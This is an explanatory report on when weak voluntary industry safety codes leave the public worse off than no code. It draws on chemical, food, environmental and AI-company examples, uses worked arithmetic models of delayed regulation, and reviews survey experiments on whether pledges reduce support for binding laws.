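# When a weak voluntary safety standard is worse than having none

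## What is a weak voluntary standard, and what does "worse than none" mean?

A voluntary code is a set of safety commitments that firms adopt without any law requiring them to. Other names for it include voluntary standard, pledge, charter and self-regulation. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, put the number of government-run voluntary environmental programmes at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Food companies have codes on salt and on marketing to children. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have codes on what they will do if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

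A binding rule is a legal requirement with a public enforcer and a penalty for breach. Firms often write a voluntary code when a binding rule has become likely. The code may prevent some harm, but it may also delay the rule or make it less likely. If it does, and the rule would have protected people much better, the public can end up less safe than if the firms had promised nothing.

### Who writes codes, and why firms join

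Some codes come from industry alone. *Part of the Solution*, a study of food companies' political strategies, lists examples including Kraft's 2003 policy on school marketing and portion size and the American Beverage Association's 2005 policy on drinks in school vending machines. The best-known trade-body code is Responsible Care. The Canadian chemical industry began it in 1984 after a series of major accidents, and it has since spread to more than 30 countries.

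Governments write some voluntary standards and invite firms to sign up, as the European Union does with its Eco-Management and Audit Scheme. Other standards are negotiated between officials and firms. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) counted more than 300 negotiated agreements in the EU, 107 of them in the Netherlands, and found that the government generally promises not to legislate unless the industry misses its target. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 American officials and the leading AI companies also agreed on a voluntary framework, for government review of frontier models.

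Campaigners sometimes take part as well. Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal brought together government, businesses, charities and public health organisations, although industry held the largest share of places on its governing bodies, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* (Magnusson and Reeve, 2015).

Coglianese and Nash find three main reasons in the research for firms to adopt voluntary standards: to avoid or reduce the cost of regulation, to please customers and neighbours, and to act on the managers' own values. The firms that join environmental programmes tend to be large and already heavily regulated, with high toxic emissions, which suggests that the first reason matters. A code can still be useful when firms join out of self-interest, because a firm that cuts its emissions to keep a regulator away has still cut them. Problems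 start when firms free-ride, gaining the reputation that a code gives while doing little or none of the work.

### Five features of strength

Whether a voluntary standard is weak depends on what it demands, whom it covers, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and who can change the text.

A standard's demands are strong if they require a measurable result by a set date, and weak if they require only an activity. When British food companies negotiated a pledge on calories under the Responsibility Deal, the final text dropped the numerical measures of progress and replaced a commitment to report on "progress" with one to report on "actions" taken. Vague demands are common. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a survey of climate research, cites a review of 61 mostly American environmental programmes, two thirds of which did not require participants to set targets and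 show that they had met them.

Coverage means the share of the *risk* that falls under the code, which can differ a good deal from the share of well-known firms that have signed it. Companies in Australia's salt-reduction programme held more than 80% of the bread market but only 60% of the breakfast cereal market.

The Canadian and French chemical industries both ran the Responsible Care programme but checked compliance differently. Since 1993 a team of four has assessed each Canadian plant, including two people from outside the industry, one of them from the local community. The teams checked whether a plant followed the codes of practice but did not measure its emissions. In France the firms reported on themselves. Both associations could expel a member that broke the code, but the Canadian one had never done so by the time Börkey and Lévêque wrote. Dutch agreements had stronger enforcement,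 because a firm faced a stricter operating licence if the authorities finally rejected its environmental plan.

A voluntary standard is also weak if the firms can lower it without anyone else's consent, because they can then undo all its other provisions. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its safety policy in September 2023 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's public archive, *Published company policies*. Some outside observers thought that the May 2025 revision weakened several commitments. No external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on gaps in AI governance. Firms can also use their freedom to amend a standard to strengthen it, as the Canadian chemical industry did when it added outside assessors.

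Research on other industries supports most of this list. *Voluntary agreements between government and business* (Bryden and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that agreements need ambitious, clearly defined targets and robust independent monitoring. It also found that some of the most effective agreements penalise firms that break the terms or refuse to join.

An invented case shows how the grading works. Suppose that thirty firms make battery packs for electric bicycles, and that some of the packs catch fire. Their trade association publishes this code:

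> Members will test each new battery pack for fire risk before sale. Where a test shows a serious hazard, members will take appropriate steps. Each member will report to the association every year on its progress. The association's board may amend this code at any time.

Eighteen firms join, with 70% of sales between them. The firms that stay out sell the cheapest packs.

| Feature | The battery code | Grade |
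|---|---|---|
| What it demands | A test, but no pass mark and no duty to withhold a pack that fails | Weak |
| Whom it covers | 70% of sales, probably without the riskiest packs | Middling |
| Who checks | Each firm reports on itself, to its own association | Weak |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Very weak |
| Who can change the text | A board of member firms, without notice | Weak |

The grades don't add up to a score. A strict pass mark would achieve little if nobody looked at the results, and even perfect checking would find very few breaches of a promise to take "appropriate steps". A row of bad grades also doesn't make the code harmful, because some members will find and fix a dangerous pack that they would otherwise have sold.

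### Worse than what?

A code does harm if it leads to worse outcomes than there would have been without it, taking into account any binding rule that would have been adopted instead.

Suppose the battery packs injure 100 people a year, and the code would prevent 10 of those injuries while a law would prevent 60. Over ten years, there would be 1,000 injuries with neither and 900 with only the code, so the code would prevent 100 injuries. But if parliament would have passed the law after two years had there been no code, the total without the code would have been 520 (two years at 100 and eight at 40). Compared with that outcome, the same code results in 380 more injuries.

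The second comparison counts against the code only if the code stops the law. If the law would arrive after two years anyway, the code prevents 20 injuries before then. In practice nobody knows whether the code would stop the law, so a full comparison has to weight each possibility by its probability.

The claim that a code is worse than none is often confused with the claim that it is inadequate, but the two need separate evidence. Perhaps the firms could have written a better code. A version with an independent laboratory and a pass mark might prevent 30 injuries a year, for a total of 700. The actual code is plainly worse than that version, but still better than nothing if no law is coming. Even the better code does worse than the law that arrives after two years.

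German industry's climate agreement of 1995 and 1996 shows how much the assessment of a voluntary standard depends on the baseline. Industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% between 1990 and 2005, and the federal government announced that it would hold off on two planned ordinances, one on waste heat and one on energy audits. Critics cited by Börkey and Lévêque pointed out that energy efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993, while the agreement implied only 1.2% a year. The promise therefore added nothing to the past trend, and it may have been a real loss compared with a future under the ordinances, especially since the agreement covered about 70% of industrial energy use and the waste-heat ordinance would have covered all of it. But the government might not have gone through with the ordinances anyway, because it was anxious to spare industry new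 burdens after reunification.

Sometimes no law is expected, so even a small benefit from a voluntary standard is a gain. *The role of HRECs in regulating medical research* reports that food companies often write nutrition codes to fend off stricter oversight. Critics say the codes have not worked, but public health observers accept that such soft options are the only feasible ones for now.

The baseline can also depend on how a government decides when to regulate. *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a study of voluntary schemes by the bird-protection charity RSPB, describes British policy in the mid-2010s, which allowed a department to regulate only after someone had shown that alternatives such as voluntary schemes could not do the job. Under such a policy, even a code that fails gives those who wrote it more time before regulation, because officials must first see that it has failed.

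### What a code can do

The battery calculation included only two effects, but a code can have several more. The direct benefit is the harm that firms prevent by doing what they promised. Delay is the political harm from making a binding rule less likely or later. Political scientists often call this preemption, but this report calls it forestalling because lawyers use "preemption" for something else. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter rules, though only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

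A ceiling effect occurs when a code's low requirements become the most that lawmakers, courts or buyers later ask for. False reassurance occurs when people take less care, or press less for protection, because they think the code protects them more than it does. For example, a cyclist might see the association's logo and so charge the battery in the hallway overnight.

A weak code can instead act as a ratchet, when firms tighten it over time or legislators use it as the first draft of a stricter rule. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, gives an example in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal aviation rules. Wildeford adds that courts often judge negligence by what comparable companies do, so a common voluntary practice can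 become a standard that laggards have to meet. But a court could also decide that following the industry's practice was enough care, which would make that practice a ceiling.

A voluntary standard that delays regulation may also weaken its own direct benefit. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when backed by the threat of mandatory regulation. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report, drew on OECD work and went further, warning that without a credible threat of other measures such agreements could be "at best ineffective and potentially very damaging". A standard that succeeds in forestalling regulation removes that threat, so firms may feel less pressure to keep their promises once those promises have satisfied legislators.

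### Why the question is pressing for AI

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Most frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the company will, for instance, tighten security around the model, restrict its use and monitor it in real time. All twelve companies describe safeguards on deployment. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. There are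 no standardised external audits, so outsiders have had limited means of checking whether a company follows its framework. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each developer sets its own thresholds.

Wildeford gives two reasons why the usual slow path from voluntary code to law may not suit AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, whereas AI systems can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task within two or three years. Lawmakers have also tended to learn from disasters. The 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law, but a sufficiently bad AI failure might leave no chance to legislate afterwards. Both problems make delay riskier, but they also make good rules harder to write in advance, which is why Wildeford argues for letting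 companies try practices out voluntarily first.

Governments have changed what they say such commitments are for. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as steps to take while officials moved "urgently on regulatory action". The one-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 refers only vaguely to future laws, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

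### A code existing and a code being endorsed

People who disagree about a code are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether it should exist, and others whether an advocate should publicly endorse it.

In the battery example, the trade association asks a fire-safety charity for permission to print its logo on the code, and will publish the code whatever the charity replies. The charity's baseline is therefore the code without the logo, not the absence of a code. Endorsing may help if the logo would persuade more firms to join. But if the logo would mainly be used to show legislators that safety advocates are satisfied, endorsing can do harm even though the code itself does some good. The charity can therefore consistently be glad that the code exists and refuse to endorse it.

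An outside group that refuses can still advise on the drafting, comment in public or grade the firms' work. In Australia, researchers scored food and drink companies' obesity and nutrition policies against public health recommendations. *Benchmarking Food and Beverage Companies on Obesity Prevention and Nutrition Policies* reports that company representatives told the evaluators the exercise had led to changes in policy and disclosure, and that the companies' poor marks gave the researchers an argument for more government regulation.

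## How can one work out whether a code does net harm?

The arithmetic behind the battery packs works for any code. Suppose that a binding rule prevents an amount of harm B each year, and that the code prevents a smaller amount, b. Without the code, the rule arrives after T0 years. With the code, it arrives after T1 years and takes the code's place. From then on the two histories are identical, so only the years before T1 count. Over those years the code prevents b × T1. Without it, people get nothing until T0 and the full rule after that, which comes to B × (T1 − T0). The code is therefore worse than none when

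b × T1 < B × (T1 − T0)

or, dividing both sides by B × T1, when

b/B < (T1 − T0)/T1

The left side is the code's strength as a fraction of the rule's, and the right side is the fraction of the total wait for the rule that the code added. So a code 30% as strong as the rule does net harm if it causes more than 30% of the wait. The battery code was a sixth as strong as a law that was two years off, so it would do net harm if it delayed the law by more than about five months.

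### One code, five outcomes

In this example, B is 1, so one unit is the value of one year of the full rule. The code is worth 0.3 a year, the rule is four years away, and the totals cover 20 years.

| What happens to the rule | Total without the code | Total with the code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code delays it to year 6 | 16 | 1.8 + 14 = 15.8 | −0.2 |
| It arrives in year 4, but the code makes it 20% weaker | 16 | 1.2 + 12.8 = 14 | −2.0 |
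| The code brings it forward to year 3 | 16 | 0.9 + 17 = 17.9 | +1.9 |
| No rule was ever coming | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| The code stops it altogether | 16 | 6 | −10 |

The two-year delay does little damage, because the code's six years of modest protection almost make up for it. A ceiling effect that weakens the rule by a fifth does ten times as much damage, even though the rule arrives on time. A delay would have to last more than four and a half years to do the same harm. The harm from a delay stops growing when the rule arrives, whereas a weakened rule provides a fifth less protection every year until legislators amend it. If they did so after five years, the code would do slightly more good than harm. An advocate who watches only the date of a law, and not its content, could easily miss the larger loss.

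Voluntary action can also bring a strict rule closer. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), by the economist Thomas Lyon in *Regulation* magazine, describes how the chemical company DuPont volunteered in 1988 to stop making CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. At the time, the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut by that year. In 1990 governments tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out by 2000, and many observers credited DuPont, which had shown that substitutes were affordable. Unlike the usual firm that signs a code, though, DuPont stood to gain more than anyone from a strict rule, because it led the market in those substitutes.

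The last two rows of the table describe the same code and the same 20 years without a law. One shows a gain of 6 and the other a loss of 10, because only in the second would a law have come without the code. With these numbers, a code that is sure to block any law is still worth having if the chance of a law was below 37.5%. If a law was certain to come, a code with more than about an 11% risk of blocking it does net harm on average, even if it causes no delay the rest of the time. The answer therefore depends largely on how likely a law was, so people who agree entirely about a code's contents can reasonably disagree about whether it does harm.

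### Harm that lasts and risk that grows

The formula treats every year alike, which is often wrong. Some pollutants stay in the environment, so a tonne released in year 1 may still be doing damage in year 20. Early cuts then count for more than late ones, which favours the code. If each year's emissions are weighted by the years of damage still to come, the two extra years of waiting make up a third of the wait but only 29% of the damage. A code worth 30% of the rule then does slightly more good than harm.

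If risk rises over time, the code has to be more effective to justify the same delay. For example, if risk grows in proportion to time, the years from 4 to 6 account for 56% of all the risk in the six-year wait, so the code would have to be more than half as effective as the rule.

The hope that a weak code will be tightened over time is also worth less when the harm is an irreversible catastrophe. With ordinary harms, a better rule later can make up for a loss now. In the table's first row, a rule only 1.5% stricter from year 6 onwards would make up for the delay. But suppose that an unregulated industry runs a 2% risk of disaster each year, that the code lowers it to 1.4%, and that the law would remove it. Four years with no code carry a total risk of 7.8%, and six years with the code carry 8.1%. The difference is small, but no later rule can make up for it once the disaster has happened.

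### How the threat of a law sets the level of a code

So far b has been fixed, but in reality firms choose it, partly with possible legislation in mind. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) and a related working paper, *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (1997), analyse a voluntary agreement as a bargain between a polluter and a regulator. If they fail to agree, a law follows only with some probability.

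The probability that a law passes determines which levels of clean-up the firm and the regulator can agree on. The firm will accept any level that costs it no more than the law would cost on average, counting the chance that no law passes. The regulator will accept any level that is worth at least as much to society as the attempt to legislate. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show that under ordinary assumptions there is always a level both will accept.

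In a hypothetical example, cutting pollution by q units costs a factory q², so each unit costs more than the one before, and each unit cut is worth 20 to society. The law would require the best level for society, 10 units, which would cost the factory 100. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the factory expects to pay 50, which would cover a voluntary cut of about 7.1 units. Leaving aside the cost of preparing a bill, the regulator would accept as little as 2.9 units, because a certain cut of 2.9 units has the same net value to society as a 50% chance of 10.

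| Chance of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the factory accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 units | 4.5 units |
| 50% | 2.9 units | 7.1 units |
| 80% | 5.5 units | 8.9 units |

Bargaining power determines where in the range the agreement falls. Under a weak threat, a tough regulator can get at most 4.5 units, which is less than the minimum of 5.5 that a feeble regulator would accept under a strong threat.

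Segerson and Miceli also find that agreements are generally stricter when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, though this isn't guaranteed. With several firms, each may hope that the others will do the work, and this free-riding makes an agreement less likely. Joint negotiation adds another difficulty, because the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome for everyone. Manzini (2000) calls this the "toughest firm principle" in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.

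These models assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, and so never signs an agreement worth less to society than trying to legislate. Hansen (1997) did not make this assumption, and could not rule out voluntary agreements that leave society worse off. An effective legislative veto reduced the danger but did not remove it.

### Why forestalling might do no harm

In the formula, every year of delay is a loss, but the formula leaves out the cost of getting a law passed. That cost is central to the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to bear the expense of entering politics, where they would compete with the firms for influence over a mandatory standard. The firms can keep consumers out of politics by cleaning up enough that a campaign is no longer worth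 the expense.

Suppose that a law would be worth 100 to the residents near a factory, and that a campaign for it would cost them 25 and have a 60% chance of success. With no code, campaigning is worth 60 − 25 = 35 to them. A code worth 35 isn't enough to stop them campaigning, because they would still have the code if the campaign failed, which makes campaigning more attractive too. The factory has to offer a code worth about 58 before they will choose not to campaign. Both sides are then better off, because the residents have 58 instead of 35 and the factory has avoided the law.

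Lyon adds in the *Regulation* article that citizens who hold off on campaigning keep the political resources they would have used. If the industry's efforts disappoint them, they can campaign later, perhaps for something stricter that builds on what the firms have already done.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of this with data. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat was greater. This supports the idea that firms respond to political pressure, but it doesn't show whether the public ended up better off. Places with many conservationists may also differ in other ways that influence firms.

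"Harmless" here also refers only to the residents' welfare after subtracting their political costs, not to the amount of pollution. When a law is harder to pass, a weaker code can forestall it. If the cost of the residents' campaign rises from 25 to 55, for example, a code worth a little over 8 is enough to stop it. The residents are still better off, with 8 instead of 5, but their protection has fallen from an expected 60 to 8. If a charity would have paid for the campaign, the residents have saved nothing and lost most of their protection.

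### When the government offers help in place of a threat

Many public programmes have no serious threat behind them. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes how one large group of them began. Early in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a broad energy tax. Industry lobbyists opposed it, and by June the White House had given up. Its October climate plan relied on subsidies and on voluntary programmes such as Green Lights, which gave companies free technical advice about efficient lighting. The plan aimed to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but the country missed that goal.

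Lyon and Maxwell treat such a programme as a small subsidy. Their model has three stages:

1. Firms decide whether to adopt a clean technology on their own initiative.
2. The regulator decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which may fail in the legislature. The more the tax would cost industry, the likelier it is to fail.
3. If there is no tax, the regulator can offer a voluntary programme that pays firms part of the cost of adopting the technology.

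The programme is weaker than the tax because a tax drives out firms whose profits are smaller than the damage they do, while a programme leaves them in business and spends some of its money on firms that would have cleaned up anyway. But the programmes were a gain once Congress had made the energy tax impossible.

The harm comes from firms expecting the programme. An industry may clean up on its own to avert a tax, and in this model, as in the one with consumers, society gains when it does. But the voluntary programme pays firms a subsidy, which they have no reason to avert. Suppose that proposing the tax is worth 50 to society, the voluntary programme is worth 52, and the clean-up that industry would have done to avert the tax is worth 55. The regulator prefers the programme to the tax. Firms expect this, so they wait for the subsidy instead of cleaning up on their own, and society gets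 52 when it could have had 55. This kind of loss is hard to notice because the regulator chose the better of the two options it had at the time.

The prospect of a programme also makes a tax harder to pass, because firms that expect help only if the tax fails have another reason to fight it. In the *Regulation* article, Lyon calls this the programmes' "dark side" and warns that they may have significant long-run costs.

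Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviews agreements made under threat separately from those that rely on financial incentives, because threats raise problems of their own. For a threat-driven code, the main uncertainty in using the formula is whether the code will remove the threat. With a subsidy programme, there may be no law to delay, and any loss depends on what firms would have done without the subsidy.

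### Where the harmless argument fails

The order of events can reverse the result. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm acts first, the regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement, and legislation comes only if the talks fail. The regulator can make a law more likely, for instance by gathering evidence for legislators. The factory in the earlier example faces an 80% chance of a law and would agree to cut as much as 8.9 units. If it voluntarily cuts 3 units before the talks begin, a law would achieve less, so the regulator puts less work into it and the chance of one drops to, say, 40%. The most the factory will agree to then falls to 6.7 units, so its early cut lowers the final result.

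A firm in this model cleans up early only when that reduces its costs in the end, so early action before a negotiation always leaves society worse off. If the regulator goes straight to legislation, early action helps, because people keep the 3 units when the bill fails. The result depends on the regulator's work affecting the *chance* that a law passes. If the work affects only how strict the law is, early action doesn't change welfare.

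The argument that a weak code is harmless also assumes that firms keep their promises. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops that assumption because almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding. The only punishment for breaking one is then the law that it delayed. Suppose that the law would cost a firm 100 today, including the cost of lobbying to soften it, and that it would take five years to arrive after a broken promise. For a firm that discounts future costs at 10% a year, that punishment is equivalent to a cost of 62 today. The firm will keep its promise only if doing so costs less than 62, but it gains by signing either way. Glachant points out that such a firm may sign with no intention of complying, "just to postpone legislative action".

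In Glachant's model, if enforcement is perfect, an agreement is always better than the law that a lobbied legislature would pass. If enforcement is imperfect, either can be better, and the regulator can't tell in advance which firms will comply. A legislature that gives way easily to lobbyists makes things worse in one respect, because a weaker law is also a weaker punishment for breaking the agreement. If nobody keeps the code, b in the formula is zero, so any delay is a net loss.

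People also have to judge the code correctly. The residents who stand down for a code worth 58 have made a good decision. If they believe a code is worth 60 when it is really worth 10, they also stand down, and they get 10 instead of the 35 or more that a campaign would have been worth to them. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the regulator sees which firms have adopted the clean technology, and the technology removes all of their pollution. Most real codes are harder to assess. Malhotra and colleagues found that people back away from strict rules after a modest programme, but one would expect this whether people had judged the programme correctly or not.

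Finally, the people at risk must be the people who could have campaigned, because a code has to satisfy only those whose opposition the firms fear. Glachant notes that in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms gain nothing from voluntary action if politics is too expensive for consumers to enter, so those consumers get no code. Others may get a code that suits somebody else. For example, a factory could win over an organised neighbourhood by moving its waste pipe a few miles downstream. If the villagers there have no lawyer and no representative who listens, the agreement will not take their losses into account.

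## Does a voluntary code weaken support for binding rules?

In those models, residents stop campaigning once a code is good enough for them. Several teams have tested whether real people do the same, usually by telling survey participants about voluntary action and then asking whether they want a law. The effect on the general public is mostly small, and in some experiments support for a law rose. The main evidence that support falls comes from a single study, which also tested activists and officials.

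### When the whole industry joins

In that study, Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on voters, activists and officials. The bird conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. The laws in question were strict ones, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

Malhotra (2019) describes the design in an article for general readers. Participants first said how strongly they supported the ban. They then read about ways companies might regulate themselves. Containers might have 30% or 70% recycled content, and half or all of the companies might take part. Participants then rated the ban again under these conditions.

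Support fell in all three groups, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each company did. In the team's simulations of the political contest, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases with no programme, 16% when every company joined a shallow programme, and 4% when every company joined a deep one. A shallow programme that every company joins therefore gives an industry about four fifths of the political benefit of a deep one.

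The packaging example shows how much a programme's effect on demand for a law can differ from its environmental benefit. Suppose that the companies are of equal size and that those outside a programme use no recycled plastic. If all of them reach 30%, the industry average is 30%. If half of them reach 70%, the average is 35%. The narrower programme does slightly more good, but the broader, less demanding one does more to reduce demand for a law. The participants needn't be making a mistake. A law's special advantage is that it binds firms that would never volunteer, and this matters less when every firm has joined a programme. Still, people who judge a code by the number of members will overrate one that requires very little.

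It is unclear how many companies must join for a voluntary programme to have an effect. Malhotra and colleagues claimed in a 2017 working paper that only near-universal programmes do. In the published article they wrote, more cautiously, that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. The programmes they described covered either 50% or 100% of companies, so they provide little evidence about levels in between, such as the battery code's 18 firms out of 30.

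### The replication

Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, report two randomised studies with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to be representative of the American population. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for companies' voluntary efforts of this kind. They registered both designs in advance and repeated the test of industry-wide action in the second study.

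The full sample showed no effect. A further analysis included only participants who had passed a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the information in an experiment has registered. In this group, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant.

For voters, the full sample is probably the better guide, because most people give an industry's code even less attention than participants give a survey. The attentive group may be more like people who follow an issue for a living. In both groups, the shift is hard to reconcile with a large effect on public opinion. It doesn't rule out the simulated 68% and 16%, because a small movement in opinion can greatly change how often each side wins if the two start out close. But those percentages depend on how the simulation turns opinions into victories, so they are weak evidence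 about how often a code would actually stop a law.

### Two beliefs that work against each other

Kim and colleagues' other studies were each about a single company and used real pledges and real proposed laws. In the first of these, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that Coca-Cola supported a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles, some learned that it opposed one, and some learned nothing about its position. (The company has done both, in different places.) Reading the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. It improved participants' view of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but it did not make the company better at persuading them for or against the law.

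The researchers designed the second study to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have fixed views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest drop in support on that issue. They gave all participants arguments against regulation so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. The voluntary efforts were Walmart's, and the materials included support from the environmental charity Friends of the Earth to make them more credible.

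Support for regulation rose among people who read about Walmart. It was about 3 points out of 100 higher than among people who had not, and about 5 points higher than the same people's support before reading. The researchers regard the smaller difference, about a seventh of a standard deviation, as too small to matter in practice.

The participants' other answers suggest that the change was so small because two beliefs largely offset each other. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so wanted regulation less. But those who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought that wanted regulation more, perhaps because a law seemed more achievable. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign what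 people read but not what they believed.

If it is right, a code's effect should depend on what its members do in public besides signing it. A trade association that promotes its code as proof that no law is needed encourages the first belief and undermines the second, while a company that signs a code and also asks for a law does the reverse.

The Walmart result can't isolate the effect of a charity's endorsement, since participants learned about the charity's support and the company's efforts together. It does show that a respected organisation can back a company's programme without reducing public support for a law.

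Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that voluntary action can increase support. In their two studies, when companies announced that they were adopting a politically contested practice, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens, public support for a law requiring it could rise. The effect depended on people's political orientation. Kim and colleagues describe earlier evidence on single firms' commitments as showing a moderate increase in support, particularly among conservatives. Someone wary of government may find a rule less objectionable once a large business already follows it.

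### What happens when critics expose a weak code

If a code did lower support for a law, critics might hope to restore that support by showing how little the code achieves. Kolcava (2022) tested whether this would work in a study of 2,112 Swiss adults, *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*. Greenwashing means exaggerating or lying about one's environmental record.

Each participant read about either disposable plastic in shops or the emissions of imported cars. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as the retailers' promise to reduce household plastic waste by almost 5% by cutting plastic packaging. A third group read the same account followed by a critical piece laid out like a magazine article. The retail version argued that replacing plastic with paper did nothing for the environment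 and that shops were selling their customers a clear conscience.

Compared with the neutral text, the criticism lowered people's rating of how effective the firms' voluntary measures were by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, or about 40% of a standard deviation. But it had no significant effect on support for laws requiring firms to report their progress, or for laws to cut the use of plastic or of petrol and diesel cars. The one exception was in the car version, where support for compulsory reporting rose by about a quarter of a point, though this was only weakly significant compared with the neutral text.

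This is partly because the account of voluntary efforts had not significantly reduced demand for a law, so there was little lost support to recover. Support for action on plastic was also already high, at 5.1 out of 7 among those who read the neutral text, which left little room for an increase.

Responses differed by political leaning. Participants on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, tended to want less government intervention after reading about voluntary efforts, and the criticism did not raise their support above the neutral group's. On the right, support tended to rise after the account of voluntary efforts and rose further after the criticism. Kolcava did not assign people's politics at random, and comparisons between small groups are less reliable than the overall result. But if the pattern holds, voluntary efforts could weaken political pressure for a law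 even when average support is unchanged, because the people who lose interest in the law are the ones most likely to have campaigned for it.

The plastic version also gives weak evidence of false reassurance. People who read about the retailers' efforts rated consumers' responsibility for reducing plastic waste 0.31 points lower, and those who also read the criticism rated it 0.42 points higher. Kolcava found no such effect for cars. The study also measured only what people said, not whether they bought less packaging.

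### When people are told how little a cheap measure does

Experiments on "nudges" have produced much larger drops in support than the experiments on corporate pledges. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. In six experiments published in 2019, participants imagined themselves as policymakers and decided whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The nudge in these experiments would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

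In the first experiment, 70% of participants adopted the tax when it was the only policy on offer. When they could also choose the nudge, only 55% adopted the tax, although they could have chosen both. Across the climate comparisons, the drop ranged from about 8 to 19 points, and some of the smaller drops were not statistically significant. A nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have rejected the tax because the climate nudge offered a painless way to address the same problem.

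The effect also appeared among people trained in public policy. Among 641 alumni of a public policy school, support for the tax was about 17 points lower when they considered the nudge first. Alumni who had worked on policy showed the effect too.

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among people who considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax was 72%. The information did not significantly reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at around 80%. So people can favour a weak measure and still want a strong one, if they know how weak the first is when they decide about the second.

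This looks more hopeful for critics than the Swiss result, but Kolcava's article attacked the firms' honesty, whereas the note about the nudge stated how much of the problem would remain. An advocate commenting on a weak code might therefore do better to say what share of the harm it leaves untouched than to accuse its members of bad faith. This inference is tentative, because a nudge is a government policy rather than a promise by companies, and the participants were choosing from a menu rather than reacting to something firms had already done.

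### AI companies' pledges

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety pledges change support for AI legislation. The closest evidence is about who people want to set the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

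People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but preferred government control to company control by only about 3 points. The preference for government was clear in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale when people rated them one at a time.

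These answers suggest that many people care much more about whether AI is safe than about who makes it safe. A code that *appeared* to make AI safe might therefore satisfy many of them. But the survey asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not about catastrophic risks from frontier models, and no participant read a company's pledge.

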